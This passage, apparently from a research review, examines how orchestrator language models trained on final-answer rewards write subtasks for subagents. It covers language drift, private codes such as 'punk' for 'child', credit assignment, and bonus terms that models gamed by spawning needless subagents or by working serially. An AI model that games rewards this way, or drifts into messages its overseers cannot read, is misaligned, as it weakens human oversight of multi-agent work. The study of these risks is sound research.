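| Both learn from the German result | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| As above, plus a reward for fluent English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| As above, plus a reward for matching the image | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Training on the German result alone improved the German but made the English much worse, a problem called *language drift*. When the input described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the" followed by "table" six times. The second agent still produced a sensible German sentence about an old man looking at a table, though it changed the black jacket to a black shirt.

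In one run, the agents used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 examples, although none of their training texts linked the two words. If both agents adopt a new word, the German needn't change, so this swap alone seems to make no difference to the result. But agents that kept closer to English produced better German than those that drifted, so training on the result alone had missed a solution that was both better and easier to read. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added rewards narrowed the search to a more stable set of messages. The model that judged fluency had also been trained on image captions, which may have helped, but one trained only on Wikipedia text still raised the German score to 26.88.

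Rewarding fluent English made swaps like "punk" rarer but did not eliminate them, because a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning. The researchers saw no such swaps once they also rewarded a match with the image. This suggests that rewarding subtask instructions for good prose would make them easier to read but would not ensure that they are faithful.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried a remedy that needs no judge of language. A copy of the agent trains briefly on the task and then writes example messages. The original agent imitates those messages for a limited number of steps, and the cycle repeats. Brief imitation picks up regular patterns but not odd exceptions, so the original language tends to survive. In a game with 3,125 objects and a known code, both task success and use of the correct code started at about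 65%. Ordinary joint training raised task success more than use of the correct code, and the new method raised both further than ordinary training did. Agents that started from random weights hardly ever used the intended words.

Of the experiments in this section, the translation game most resembles an orchestrator and a subagent. The first agent knows a human language, its message is all the second agent receives, and the reward depends on the final result. The main differences are that the networks were tiny by current standards and that the second agent kept learning, so it could adapt to the unusual use of "punk". A subagent with fixed weights and a fixed prompt would take the word in its usual sense and probably fail.

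Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the language of a model's own reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without any loss of reward. Training on written examples limits how far it can move. The proof covers every sequence of models whose reward never falls, so it shows that such drift is possible, but not that training tends to cause it.

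Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest achievable reward. Their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning, so this doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce performance. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but gives the wrong answer with probability 0.001. The KL divergence from human behaviour is then about 0.37. If the chance of a wrong answer falls to one in a million, the divergence rises to about 1.06, although the reasoning hasn't changed. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can produce the result, but argue that if a model gives correct answers after reasoning that would lead people to wrong ones, the meaning of the reasoning has changed. They have not yet tested the theorem by experiment.

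Their experiments trained three small language models on school mathematics problems, either by reward or on written solutions, with five runs of each. To measure readability, they showed other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the trained model's answer. For two of the models, Llama and Gemma, reasoning trained by reward was harder to follow than reasoning trained on written solutions. It was also harder for other runs of the same model to follow, so the runs seem to have diverged from one another. This fits the argument that chance decides between tied solutions. However, Llama and Gemma solved only 23% and 12% of the problems after reward training, so some of their reasoning may have been hard to follow because it was poor.

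The third model, Qwen, hardly drifted. It could already solve about 61% of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller therefore suspect that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. If the same holds for delegation, an orchestrator would be more likely to keep its usual language on tasks it can already divide well than on tasks that require it to learn a new way of working. The comparison is loose because, unlike a message to a subagent, a chain of thought has no separate reader during training.

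## Language models trained to delegate from the final result

*General learned delegation by clones* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SELFCEST, a small system in which an orchestrator and its subagents learn together from the final result. It starts from Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters that already follows written instructions. The model gets one new tool that starts a copy of itself, a *clone*, in a separate context. The original instance, the *root*, is the orchestrator, and the clones are its subagents. The root writes an instruction for each clone, which returns a short answer. The root can start several clones at once, wait for their answers and start more before it gives its final answer.

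### What "unrewarded" means

SELFCEST treats the root and all its clones as a single process in which each action is one token, a word or a piece of a word. Starting a clone is just a particular sequence of tokens. The gradient of the expected reward is then

∇J = E[ R · Σ Σ ∇ log π(token | context) ],

where the outer sum runs over the root and every clone, and the inner sum over the tokens each of them wrote. In place of R, training uses the reward relative to other attempts at the same question. The model tries each question four times, and an attempt with reward R gets

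A = (R − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the four attempts.

The root wrote the instruction, so the instruction's tokens receive a gradient. Training makes every token in the attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, whichever instance wrote it. But A is a single number for the whole attempt, and no part of it depends on whether an instruction was clear, sensible or faithful.

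Training can affect the subtasks, and their content can affect the reward, because a clone that receives the wrong numbers will usually return the wrong answer. But the reward depends on an instruction only through the final answer and the number of tokens used. Two instructions that lead to the same answer with the same number of tokens earn the same reward, however different they look to a person.

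The instruction also enters the gradient a second time, as context for the clone's answer. The root learns what to write and the clone learns how to respond, using the same weights. They can therefore change together, as the two translation agents did when they came to use "punk" for "child".

### Correct answers minus length

The reward for one attempt is

R = C − 0.3 · L(n_root − 512, 256) − 0.2 · L(n_clone − 512, 512),

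where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, n_root is the number of tokens the root used, and n_clone is the number the longest clone used. L(x, r) is 1 − e^(−x/r) if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A malformed tool call costs another 0.05. A correct attempt with a root of 768 tokens and a longest clone of 1,024 earns 1 − 0.19 − 0.13 = 0.68.

These terms work like the limits and penalties in the corridor. A clone can't write more than 1,024 tokens, so it fails on a long calculation, much as the worker got lost after four steps. Only the longest clone's output counts towards the penalty, so ten clones of 500 tokens add no more to it than one does, apart from the tokens the root needs to instruct them. The reward therefore favours pieces of moderate size but not any particular place to cut.

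Li and colleagues illustrate one training step with the task (a × b + c × d) × e × f, where the letters stand for numbers of five to seven digits:

| Attempt | Subtasks | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a × b; c × d; the rest (clone gets stuck); the rest again | Right |
| 2 | a × b + c × d (clone gets it wrong); e × f; the rest | Wrong |
| 3 | e × f; a × b; c × d; the rest | Right |
| 4 | a × b (clone gets it wrong); the rest (clone gets stuck) | Wrong |

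Leaving length aside, the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so A is +1, −1, +1 and −1. Attempts 1 and 3 divide the task differently but get the same credit. In attempts 2 and 3, a clone receives the same subtask, e × f, and answers it correctly. Training makes that clone's tokens more likely in attempt 3 and less likely in attempt 2, only because a different clone in attempt 2 makes a mistake.

### Which clones learn from an attempt

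A fairer signal for a clone would be the difference between the reward and what the reward would have been without that clone's work. Calculating it means rerunning everything the root did afterwards, which is too expensive. Li and colleagues instead multiplied A by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 for each clone, and compared three versions:

| Gate | When a clone's tokens count | Best accuracy in four runs |
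|---|---|---|
| Format | The clone returned an answer that a program could read | 0.86 |
| Quality | More, the fewer faults the clone had, such as an unfinished or cut-off answer | 0.73 |
| Use | The clone's answer appeared in the root's final reasoning | 0.40 |

The gate based on use comes closest to measuring what a clone contributed, yet it did worst. It credited the wrong clones when the root happened to produce the same text. The format gate doesn't check a subtask's content, so a clone that solves the wrong problem still passes if its output is in the right format. Each result is the best of four runs, so the results don't show how much the runs varied.

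Without any gate, the model forgot how to call the tool in five of eight runs and stayed worse than before training. The other three runs were unstable, with sudden drops in reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that gating biases the gradient, but they found it indispensable.

### The subtasks that SELFCEST's root wrote

Early in two training runs, the root started as many clones as it could. To calculate an expression of the form (a + b) × c + d − e + f, it started one clone for a + b, another for (a + b) × c, and so on up to the whole expression. The last two clones ran out of tokens. The root discarded their unusable answers, took the result for (a + b) × c + d, and started one more clone to finish the calculation.

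Each of these instructions is readable, but a person would be unlikely to divide the work this way, because every clone repeats the work of the one before it. The habit disappeared as training went on. According to Li and colleagues, it appeared while accuracy was still too low for the penalty on the longest clone to matter. A clone that calculates the whole expression is much longer than one that adds two numbers, so the penalty probably removed the habit. If so, the penalty favoured the more sensible split only because its longest clone was shorter.

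Later attempts looked much more alike. In one attempt from a group of four, the root divided a sum of three products among eight clones and got every part right, but the clone that added up the results made an error. All the clones in that attempt got a negative A. The other three attempts used almost the same subtasks in a slightly different order and succeeded. Li and colleagues suggest that the gradients from the successful attempts partly made up for the failure.

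With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the advantage A is +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. The four values add up to zero, as they do whatever the rewards are. If the same instruction follows the same text in all four attempts, its gradients therefore cancel, and the update neither strengthens nor weakens it. So this kind of training acts only on differences between attempts and leaves a habit they all share largely unchanged.

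In the paper's opening example, the root has to find the first three digits of 612² + 99³ + 16⁵, and three clones correctly return 374,544, 970,299 and 1,048,576. The root then asks a fourth clone to add them, but the instruction as printed contains 1,048,570 instead of 1,048,576. The attempt still earns full reward because only the first three digits of the sum count, and they would be the same for any third number from 1,045,157 to 1,055,156.

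This is apparently a faulty instruction that the reward did not correct, but it may well be a typo. The fourth clone's answer is 2,393,419, which is the sum with the correct number, while the printed numbers add up to 2,393,413. The example shows what such a reward would allow, but it is poor evidence that the model actually gave a faulty instruction.

Training on arithmetic also helped with other problems. After mixed training, SELFCEST solved 47% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% after longer training on competition problems alone. The original model also solved 47% but used more than twice as many tokens.

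### Conductor, an orchestrator with fixed workers

SELFCEST trains the subagents along with the orchestrator, whereas *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trains only the orchestrator. This orchestrator, the Conductor, has 7 billion parameters and directs seven larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question it writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a subtask in ordinary language, the model that should do it, and which earlier answers that model can see. The answer from the last step is the final answer.

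The reward is 0 if a program can't read the plan, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The reward has no length penalty, and training doesn't penalize moving away from the pretrained model. A private code would normally fail because the workers can't adapt.

The Conductor's plans often looked like ones a person would write. For a question about how much more Pam pays than Susan for discounted tickets, it had one model calculate Susan's total, another Pam's, and a third the difference. For programming problems, it often assigned the strategy to one model and the code to another, and late in training it began adding checking steps. It used three steps on average, although five would have earned the same reward, and it used fewer for questions of fact than for programming. Occasionally it had a stronger model come up with the subtasks.

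Some of the printed examples call for caution. One question asks whether the letters a and b are ever next to each other in a string, but a subtask printed below it is about transforming one string into another. Other questions have similar mismatches, so this is probably a mistake in preparing the examples.

Nielsen and colleagues also retrained the Conductor under different conditions, which changed the scores as follows:

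| Version | Mathematics | General knowledge | Reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with worked examples from other subjects | 89.3 | 93.1 | 42.6 | 64.3 |
| Worked examples from the same subjects | 88.2 | 92.3 | 42.6 | 58.3 |
| No worked examples | 82.0 | 92.7 | 41.5 | 54.9 |
| No written subtasks | 88.5 | 92.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 |

In the last version, every chosen model got the instruction "Solve the user question" instead of a subtask written by the Conductor. On three of the four subjects this lowered the score by less than a point, which is close to the uncertainty in the measurements. The workers were strong enough to solve most of these problems whatever the subtask was, so the Conductor's choice of subtask had little effect on its reward. In programming, where answers have to satisfy many detailed requirements, written subtasks added nearly six points.

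The worked examples are four complete plans in the Conductor's prompt, taken from earlier training runs. Nielsen and colleagues think that examples from other subjects work better because the Conductor can't copy them and has to explore. Copying does seem possible, since one plan they present as typical, for a medical question, matches a worked example almost word for word, including the question. That plan is therefore weak evidence of what the reward taught the Conductor.

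The Conductor also did well on kinds of tests it was not trained on. With tight limits on the workers' output, it scored 66.7 on a mathematics competition, where the best single worker scored 46.7, and 81.3 on graduate-level science questions, where the best scored 75.3. Much of this gain can come from choosing the right worker. In a comparison with looser limits, dividing the work on the science questions added almost nothing unless the parts went to different models. The Conductor scored 87.5 with all its workers and 82.6 when every step had to go to GPT-5, which scored 82.3 by itself.

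### Recursive language models

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the orchestrator delegate by writing code. The system stores a long input as a variable instead of having the model read it directly, and the model writes short programs that look at parts of the input, split it up and call a language model on the pieces. A short loop can send the same instruction with hundreds of different passages, so a supervisor may need to read only that instruction to know what most of the calls were for.

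Most of the models in these experiments had not been trained for this role. They usually looked at a sample of the input before splitting it, and sometimes used what they already knew to narrow the search first. A model's first split strongly affected its score, though models often recovered from a bad one. On a task that requires labelling nearly every line of a long input, adding worked examples to GPT-5's prompt improved its first split and its final score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

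Hints on how to divide a problem also improved results. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with recursive calls, and 65.6% with recursive calls and hints. Without hints, a capable model can divide a problem in a way that works worse than not dividing it. On the mathematics problems in that set, GPT-5.2 solved 26.0% alone but only 5.6% with recursive calls, and adding hints raised this to 32.0%.

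The main trained model in that work learned by imitating 1,000 selected runs of a larger model, and only a small extra experiment used reward. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) relied on reward much more heavily. Its training compares four attempts at each question, as SELFCEST does, but only the root's tokens receive a gradient. These include the subtask instructions it writes but not the subagents' answers. The subagents still change somewhat because they use the same weights as the root.

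After training on short inputs, the system also did better on long ones. Its score rose from 0.02 to 0.88 on a search task with inputs 64 times longer than in training, and from 0.32 to 0.60 on a labelling task with inputs eight times longer. It improved on new subjects too, for example from 0.12 to 0.30 at finding related mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to the size of the pieces, because each call to a model resembles something the model can already do, even when the whole task is unfamiliar.

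A related experiment suggests that separate contexts help even when the reward doesn't influence how the task is split. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained models on calculations that were already divided into subproblems. A model that solved each subproblem in a separate context stayed accurate on calculations much longer than those in training, while a model given all the earlier work failed on slightly longer ones. With all the earlier work in context, a model can learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer in training. Good transfer therefore doesn't show that the reward led the model to the right subtasks.

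The reward didn't lead different models to delegate in the same way, either. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the same short tasks and tested them on harder ones. The first went from an average of 697 subagent calls per task to 417, relying more on ordinary code, and its score rose by 7.0 points. The second went from 87 calls to 214, and its score rose by 2.4 points. The models and some training settings differed, so this doesn't show that the two ways of delegating earn equal reward, but it does show how much the outcome depended on the starting point.

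Imitating good splits had a stronger effect than learning from reward. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 propose a way to divide each kind of task and build artificial practice tasks that called for it. When the second of these models learned from reward on the practice tasks, it delegated in 45% of test runs, about as often as before, and its average score rose from 46.1 to 52.9. When it instead imitated runs that followed the proposed splits, it delegated in 97% of test runs and averaged 58.5. Reward training had missed a better division, as it did with the modular networks that missed the correct assignment of rules.

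In three of the eight kinds of practice task, a program took the place of the subagents and returned prepared answers based on the passages the root sent. The wording of the question sent with each passage probably had little effect on the reward in these tasks, because no model had to understand it.

### Why credit gets harder to assign in long runs

Chenchen Zhang (not the Zhang who wrote about recursive language models) informally describes how the credit for each decision gets lost in noise as runs get longer. The clone that was right but got a negative A is a small example of this problem.

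Suppose an attempt succeeds only if all its clones are right, and each clone is independently right 90% of the time. With three clones, a correct clone ends up in a failed attempt 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. This rises to 61% with ten clones and 86% with twenty, so most correct work in these larger attempts would count as part of a failure.

The other informal point by Zhang was that records don't show what would have happened without a subagent. To learn the value of starting one, a system needs to estimate

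E[R | history, start] − E[R | history, don't start],

for the same history in both terms. Records of past runs mix different histories. Suppose an orchestrator delegates mostly when the question is hard:

| | Delegated | Not delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 40 of 80 right (50%) | 6 of 20 right (30%) |
| Easy questions | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 72 of 80 right (90%) |
| All questions | 59 of 100 right (59%) | 78 of 100 right (78%) |

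Delegating helps with both kinds of question, but the totals make it look harmful. If the orchestrator delegated every hard question, the records would contain no undelegated hard questions for comparison.

Making four attempts at each question helps a little, because all four start from the same history. If some delegate and others don't, their rewards can be compared. But the histories usually differ once the root has received its first answers, so a later decision to start another clone can't be evaluated in the same way.

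Zhang describes a trade-off in which a designer can either reward intermediate decisions directly, such as the decision to work in parallel, or keep a single final reward and put more effort into dividing the credit. Li and colleagues suggest asking a language model to judge how much each clone influenced the answer. As with the Lisbon trip, even a perfect judge of influence would leave attempts 1 and 3 in the arithmetic example tied.

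### Where the readable subtasks come from

The subtasks printed in these papers are in plain English or readable code, although the models were not rewarded for readability. This counts against the strong form of the claim, since something in training evidently favours readable subtasks. The models most likely learned to write this way from human text before they were trained to delegate. Nielsen and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the Conductor, without training them for the role. With three strong workers to choose from, these models averaged 70.0 and 71.6 over four tests, compared with 75.6 for the Conductor. Models could therefore write workable subtasks in English before any reward for delegation.

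Training then had little opportunity to change this. The Conductor was trained for 200 updates with 256 attempts each, or 51,200 attempts in total. If the pretrained model would use a particular private code once in a million attempts, there is about a 95% chance that the code never came up, and the reward can't favour a code that the model never tries. Gradual changes, such as dropping a word here and there, are more likely to come up and could add up over a much longer training run.

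It also matters whether the models reading the subtasks can learn. The Conductor's workers were fixed, so the task nearly required ordinary language. The Conductor's readable plans therefore don't show that an orchestrator would keep to English if its workers could learn a private code. SELFCEST has more room for such a code because the root and the clones learn together. But most of its published subtasks are arithmetic, and an instruction such as "Compute 612²" leaves very little to abbreviate.

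## Language models given extra rewards for delegating

In 2022, before language models commonly delegated work to copies of themselves, Uesato and colleagues tested how a reward for right answers affects the steps that lead to them. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate solutions written by people, which is a form of process feedback because it covers every step. Another started with five worked examples in its prompt and was then repeatedly trained on its own solutions that had the right final answer.

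The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time after imitation and 23.5% after training on final answers. When the final answer was right, human raters found mistakes in the reasoning in 11.4% of cases after imitation and 19.8% after training on final answers, but they disagreed often enough that the size of this gap is uncertain. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, so a reward for the final answer would give it full marks, even though it justified the second step by writing that there are "2 days in a day".

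The starting point also mattered, because the model mostly kept the habits it had learned from people. When the researchers took the model that had imitated people and trained it on final answers, its wrong answers fell to 20.2%, but mistakes in the reasoning behind its right answers barely changed, at 12.1%.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a second model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that the model finds it easier to check the steps than to work out the answer. When they used its score as the reward in place of the final answer, mistakes in the reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. But they warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to the right answer. A poor way of splitting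 a task can still lead to the right answer, as the alphabetical split of the Lisbon trip always does.

Later researchers have applied intermediate rewards to delegation. Delegation is harder to grade than a school problem because an orchestrator makes up new subtasks for every request, with no reference solution to check them against. Most designers have therefore rewarded something easier to measure, such as the number of subagents at work, the format of the plan or the success of each subtask.

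### Rewards for using more subagents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes an orchestrator that creates subagents and runs them in parallel. The team trained only the orchestrator, because whether the final answer is right doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. The subagents are frozen copies of an earlier version of the model. The team started with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

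The reward is

R = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf measures the quality of the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. It addresses *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator goes back to doing everything itself. A reward for creating subagents leads to a new problem, *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. The term r_finish therefore rewards subtasks that subagents complete. It discourages impossible subtasks, but a subagent that only has to look up today's date will also finish.

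The team lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the final result is rewarded. The two bonuses can still have a lasting effect, because if two ways of dividing a task are equally good, the orchestrator may well keep using the one the bonuses favoured early on. A temporary bonus can therefore decide between them without lowering the final reward, as a small preference for readable subtasks may.

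The team also limits how long an attempt can take, measured in *critical steps*. An attempt consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents. The total is

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent),

summed over the stages. Suppose the Lisbon organiser has to check the websites of 30 hotels, at one step each. Doing this alone takes 30 steps, plus one to write the answer. With three subagents, the organiser could divide the hotels by neighbourhood, into groups of 12, 10 and 8. Starting the subagents takes one step, the slowest takes 12, and writing the answer takes one, which makes 14. If the organiser divides the hotels alphabetically into three groups of 10, the total is 1 + 10 + 1 = 12. With a limit of 12 critical steps, only the alphabetical split would finish in time.

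The measure favours subtasks of equal length, whatever they are about. Work that doesn't delay the slowest subagent also doesn't change the total. For example, a fourth subagent could spend eight steps reading about hotels in Madrid, and the total would still be 12.

The practice tasks also encouraged delegation. Many required searching more independent sources than one agent could easily cover within its limits, although the prompts didn't tell the model to work in parallel. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the trained system scored 78.4% with subagents and 60.6% without them. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items, subagents raised its score from 72.7% to 79.0% and let it reach a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Part of the gain on BrowseComp probably comes from giving each subagent a fresh context, since a single agent that discarded its old context scored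 74.9%. These comparisons don't measure the effect of the two temporary bonuses.

Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, did remove a bonus to see what it contributed. Their method, AsyncThink, trains a model with 4 billion parameters to act as both an organiser and its workers. The organiser hands a question to a worker, carries on thinking, and collects the answer when it needs it. The reward is

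R = accuracy + λ · min(η/c, τ)/τ,

where c is the number of agents available and η is the average number working at the same time. An attempt that breaks the rules of the format, for example by asking for the answer to a question the organiser never handed out, gets a fixed penalty instead.

The threshold τ caps the bonus. With four agents and τ = 0.5, a model earns half the bonus when an average of one agent is working and all of it when the average is two or more. Chi and colleagues added the cap because keeping workers busy is usually easier than finding the right answer, so a model could otherwise collect the bonus and neglect the question.

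On a set of competition mathematics problems, AsyncThink solved 73.3% with the bonus and 71.3% without it. Removing the bonus lowered the average share of the four agents at work from 44.8% to 26.1%, barely above the 25% that results when one agent works at a time, so training had come close to serial collapse. The time to reach an answer, counted in steps of text generation, rose from about 1,460 to 1,930.

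The bonus depends on how many agents are writing, not on what they write about. In one published example, the organiser had to combine numbers to reach 888 in four different ways. It asked a worker to try combinations that use multiplication and looked for others itself. If it had asked the worker to try the whole problem again, both would have been just as busy and the bonus would have been the same. Only the accuracy term could have favoured the more sensible request, and only if that request led to more correct solutions.

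Chi and colleagues also tried an extra reward for handing out new questions after collecting earlier answers, to encourage the organiser to build on its workers' results. Training became unstable, and the organiser sometimes learned to wait for each answer before handing out the next question. This earns the extra reward, because nearly every new question follows an earlier answer, but it loses most of the benefit of having several workers.

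### Rewards for well-formed plans

A plan can also fail because the system can't run it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, train an orchestrator that sets one milestone at a time and then writes a plan for reaching it. The plan lists subtasks, the agent that should do each one and which subtasks depend on others. A *completeness reward* of 1 requires all of the following:

- The milestone or plan has every required field in the expected format.
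- The dependencies refer to real subtasks and don't run in a circle.
- Every subtask goes to an agent that exists.
- Running the plan produces a result.

Otherwise the reward is 0, for example if a plan assigns "Find a hotel near the river" to a helper who isn't on the team. The check fixes broken plans, but it gives all working plans the same reward, including those written in private code.

The orchestrator also receives rewards for performance and cost, which Liu and colleagues calculate in a way that reduces how much credit is diluted over long runs. They return to a decision in the middle of an attempt, keep everything that happened before it, and have the orchestrator decide again. This lets them compare alternatives with the same history, which records of ordinary runs rarely provide. The cost reward compares each decision with its alternatives. The performance reward depends on how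 many of the attempts that follow a decision succeed, and it adjusts for small samples. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, four in four earn 0.996, and no successes earn 0.5.

Across seven tests, the system scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the best competing method. But two milestones that lead to equally many successes at the same cost earn the same reward, even if their wording is very different. The prompt asks for concrete, independently verifiable milestones, so the preference for sensible milestones comes from the instructions, not the completeness reward.

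Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, also reward correct format, but mainly when the answer is wrong. Their orchestrator divides a task and chooses a model and a method for each part. With b = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the main reward is

R = b · (1 − 0.1 · cost) + (1 − b) · S,

where the cost runs from 0 to 1, and S is a bonus of at most 0.10 for a plan in the correct format. A right answer therefore earns between 0.9 and 1, and a wrong one at most 0.1. This stops the orchestrator from collecting a high reward for cheap plans that fail, while still giving it something to learn from on questions it can't yet solve. There are also very small rewards for valid steps and for repairing mistakes.

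The cost term can break ties between plans, but it favours the lower-cost plan rather than the clearer one. The system averaged 77.0% over 13 tests, about 16% above the strongest competing workflow-based system. Before reward training, the orchestrator had learned to imitate 61,201 successful runs produced with a stronger model. This imitation is a more likely source of how it divides tasks than a bonus for correct format.

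### Marking each subtask as a pass or fail

SELFCEST gave a clone that did its job a negative signal whenever another clone's mistake spoiled the answer. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, avoid this by marking every subtask separately. Their method, RAO, trains one model to act at every level, and subagents can create subagents of their own. Each agent's reward is

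R = s + λ · (average s of the subagents it created),

where s is 1 if the agent succeeded at its own task and 0 if it failed. With λ = 0.4, an agent that succeeds and has four subagents, three of which succeed, earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. If the agent itself fails, it earns 0.3. Training then subtracts the average reward that the top-level agents earned in the other attempts at the same task. If half of those succeeded, a subagent that did its job gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, even when its own attempt failed as a whole.

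Gandhi and colleagues tested the method in TextCraft-Synth, a game in which an agent makes an item from ingredients, some of which it has to make first. The trained system solved 79% of the test problems when every subagent received only the top-level agent's reward, and 89% when each subagent received a reward for its own subtask. After longer training, the recursive system solved 96% of a mixed set of problems, compared with 73% for an agent working alone. On the hardest problems, the recursive system solved 88% and the lone agent solved 20%.

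The bonus for successful subagents has to be an average. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the average with a count, so that three successes earned 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The model then created more and more subagents for easy and unnecessary subtasks. Each training step took longer, and after about 40 steps the success rate fell sharply. With the average, training stayed stable for all 50 steps of the experiment.

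Averaging still leaves some incentive to choose easy subtasks. A single trivial subtask earns the full bonus of 0.4, while a necessary subtask that succeeds half the time earns 0.2 on average. The researchers used the bonus in only one of their three main settings, where the model needed an extra incentive to delegate.

Marking each subtask pass or fail does more to fix what the subtask means than rewarding the number of subagents. In the corridor example, the manager and worker could swap the meanings of "middle" and "end" without affecting the return. If a program checked whether the worker reached the place named in the message, using the ordinary meanings of the words, a worker that heard "end" and stopped at position 5 would fail, so the swapped code would get less reward. In TextCraft-Synth, an agent delegates by listing the items it wants and how many, and a program checks whether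 the subagent made them. A private code such as "7, blue" would fail because no item has that name.

The mark doesn't determine which subtasks to create. If the worker reaches every position the manager names, all 512 splits of the corridor earn 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The reward can therefore favour faithful subtasks and still be the same for a sensible split as for a strange one.

In many tasks no program can check a subtask, so Gandhi and colleagues used a language model as the judge. For web research, they told the judge to reward delegation only if the subtasks are useful and "concrete, non-overlapping", and to fail a subagent that passes on nearly its whole task, even if its answer is right. Of the rewards in this section, this one depends most directly on the content of the subtasks. It would probably rule out the private code, which the judge couldn't read, but having one helper search companies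 from A to M and another from N to Z would still give concrete subtasks that don't overlap.

The trained system answered 40% of 50 new research questions, compared with 24% for a single agent. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of the judge's instructions. The agent's own prompt already included an instruction to break the question into "a small number of meaningful subquestions".

### Success criteria written in advance

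In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass-or-fail mark is too coarse, that calling a judge for every subtask is expensive, and that neither shows whether the parent agent created the right subtasks. Their method, SERA, has the parent write weighted success criteria before its subagent starts work, and nobody can change them afterwards to suit what the subagent did.

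Suppose the Lisbon organiser asks for a hotel and writes three criteria: near the river (weight 0.5), under 120 euros a night (0.3) and breakfast included (0.2). The subagent finds a cheap hotel by the river without breakfast, so it earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If it doesn't complete the subtask, it earns 0 whatever the criteria. The same model writes the criteria, does the work and later scores it.

If the model were trained on the final reward to write criteria, its criteria and its scoring could drift together, as the translation agents' language did, until high scores meant very little. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the criteria separately. They run the same subtask eight times from the same starting point and have a program or an outside judge decide which runs succeeded. The reward for the criteria is higher when the successful runs score above the failed ones by a sufficient margin.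 If the margin is 0.2 and a success scores 0.7 while a failure scores 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.1.

A subtask can have good criteria and not be worth doing. An organiser could ask for the number of bridges in Lisbon and write clear criteria, and the subagent could earn full marks for an answer the trip doesn't need.

### A reward for the shape of the tree

SERA has another reward that is meant to teach the model how to divide a task. An attempt forms a tree, with the top-level agent as the root and each subagent as a branch. A *leaf* is an agent that creates no subagents. For each delegation, the *leaf-coverage reward* is

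R × (leaves under this delegation) / (leaves in the whole tree),

where R is the reward for the final result. Training applies it only to the words of the subtask instruction, but nothing in the formula depends on those words.

Suppose the organiser creates two subagents. The first creates three subagents of its own, and the second works alone, so the tree has four leaves. Here are three ways of wording the organiser's instructions, all of which lead to a good itinerary:

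| Delegation | By kind of booking | By alphabet | By private code | Leaves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Book the flights and hotel" | "Check companies A to M" | "7, blue" | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Second | "Choose the sights" | "Check companies N to Z" | "2, green" | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

The rewards are the same in all three cases because the trees have the same shape.

The formula can even favour a breakdown that hardly divides the task. If the organiser hands the whole trip to one subagent, which plans it alone, that delegation covers every leaf and earns 1. If the organiser splits the trip evenly among four subagents, each delegation earns 0.25. Training subtracts the average delegation reward in other attempts at the same task from each delegation's reward. With just these two attempts, both successful, handing over everything gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each part of the four-way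 split gets 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Lyu and colleagues say that trivial hand-offs earn almost nothing, which is true of a tiny subtask in a large tree but not of passing on the entire task.

Other parts of the method counteract this. Each agent can take only 20 steps, so a subagent can't finish a long task alone, and only two of every 20 training updates use leaf coverage. The researchers don't report that their agents began to hand over whole tasks.

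They compared SERA with RAO on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which several agents share one kitchen and may need the same knife or stove. All the systems started from the same model with 4 billion parameters. The figures are average success rates over three runs:

| Version | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
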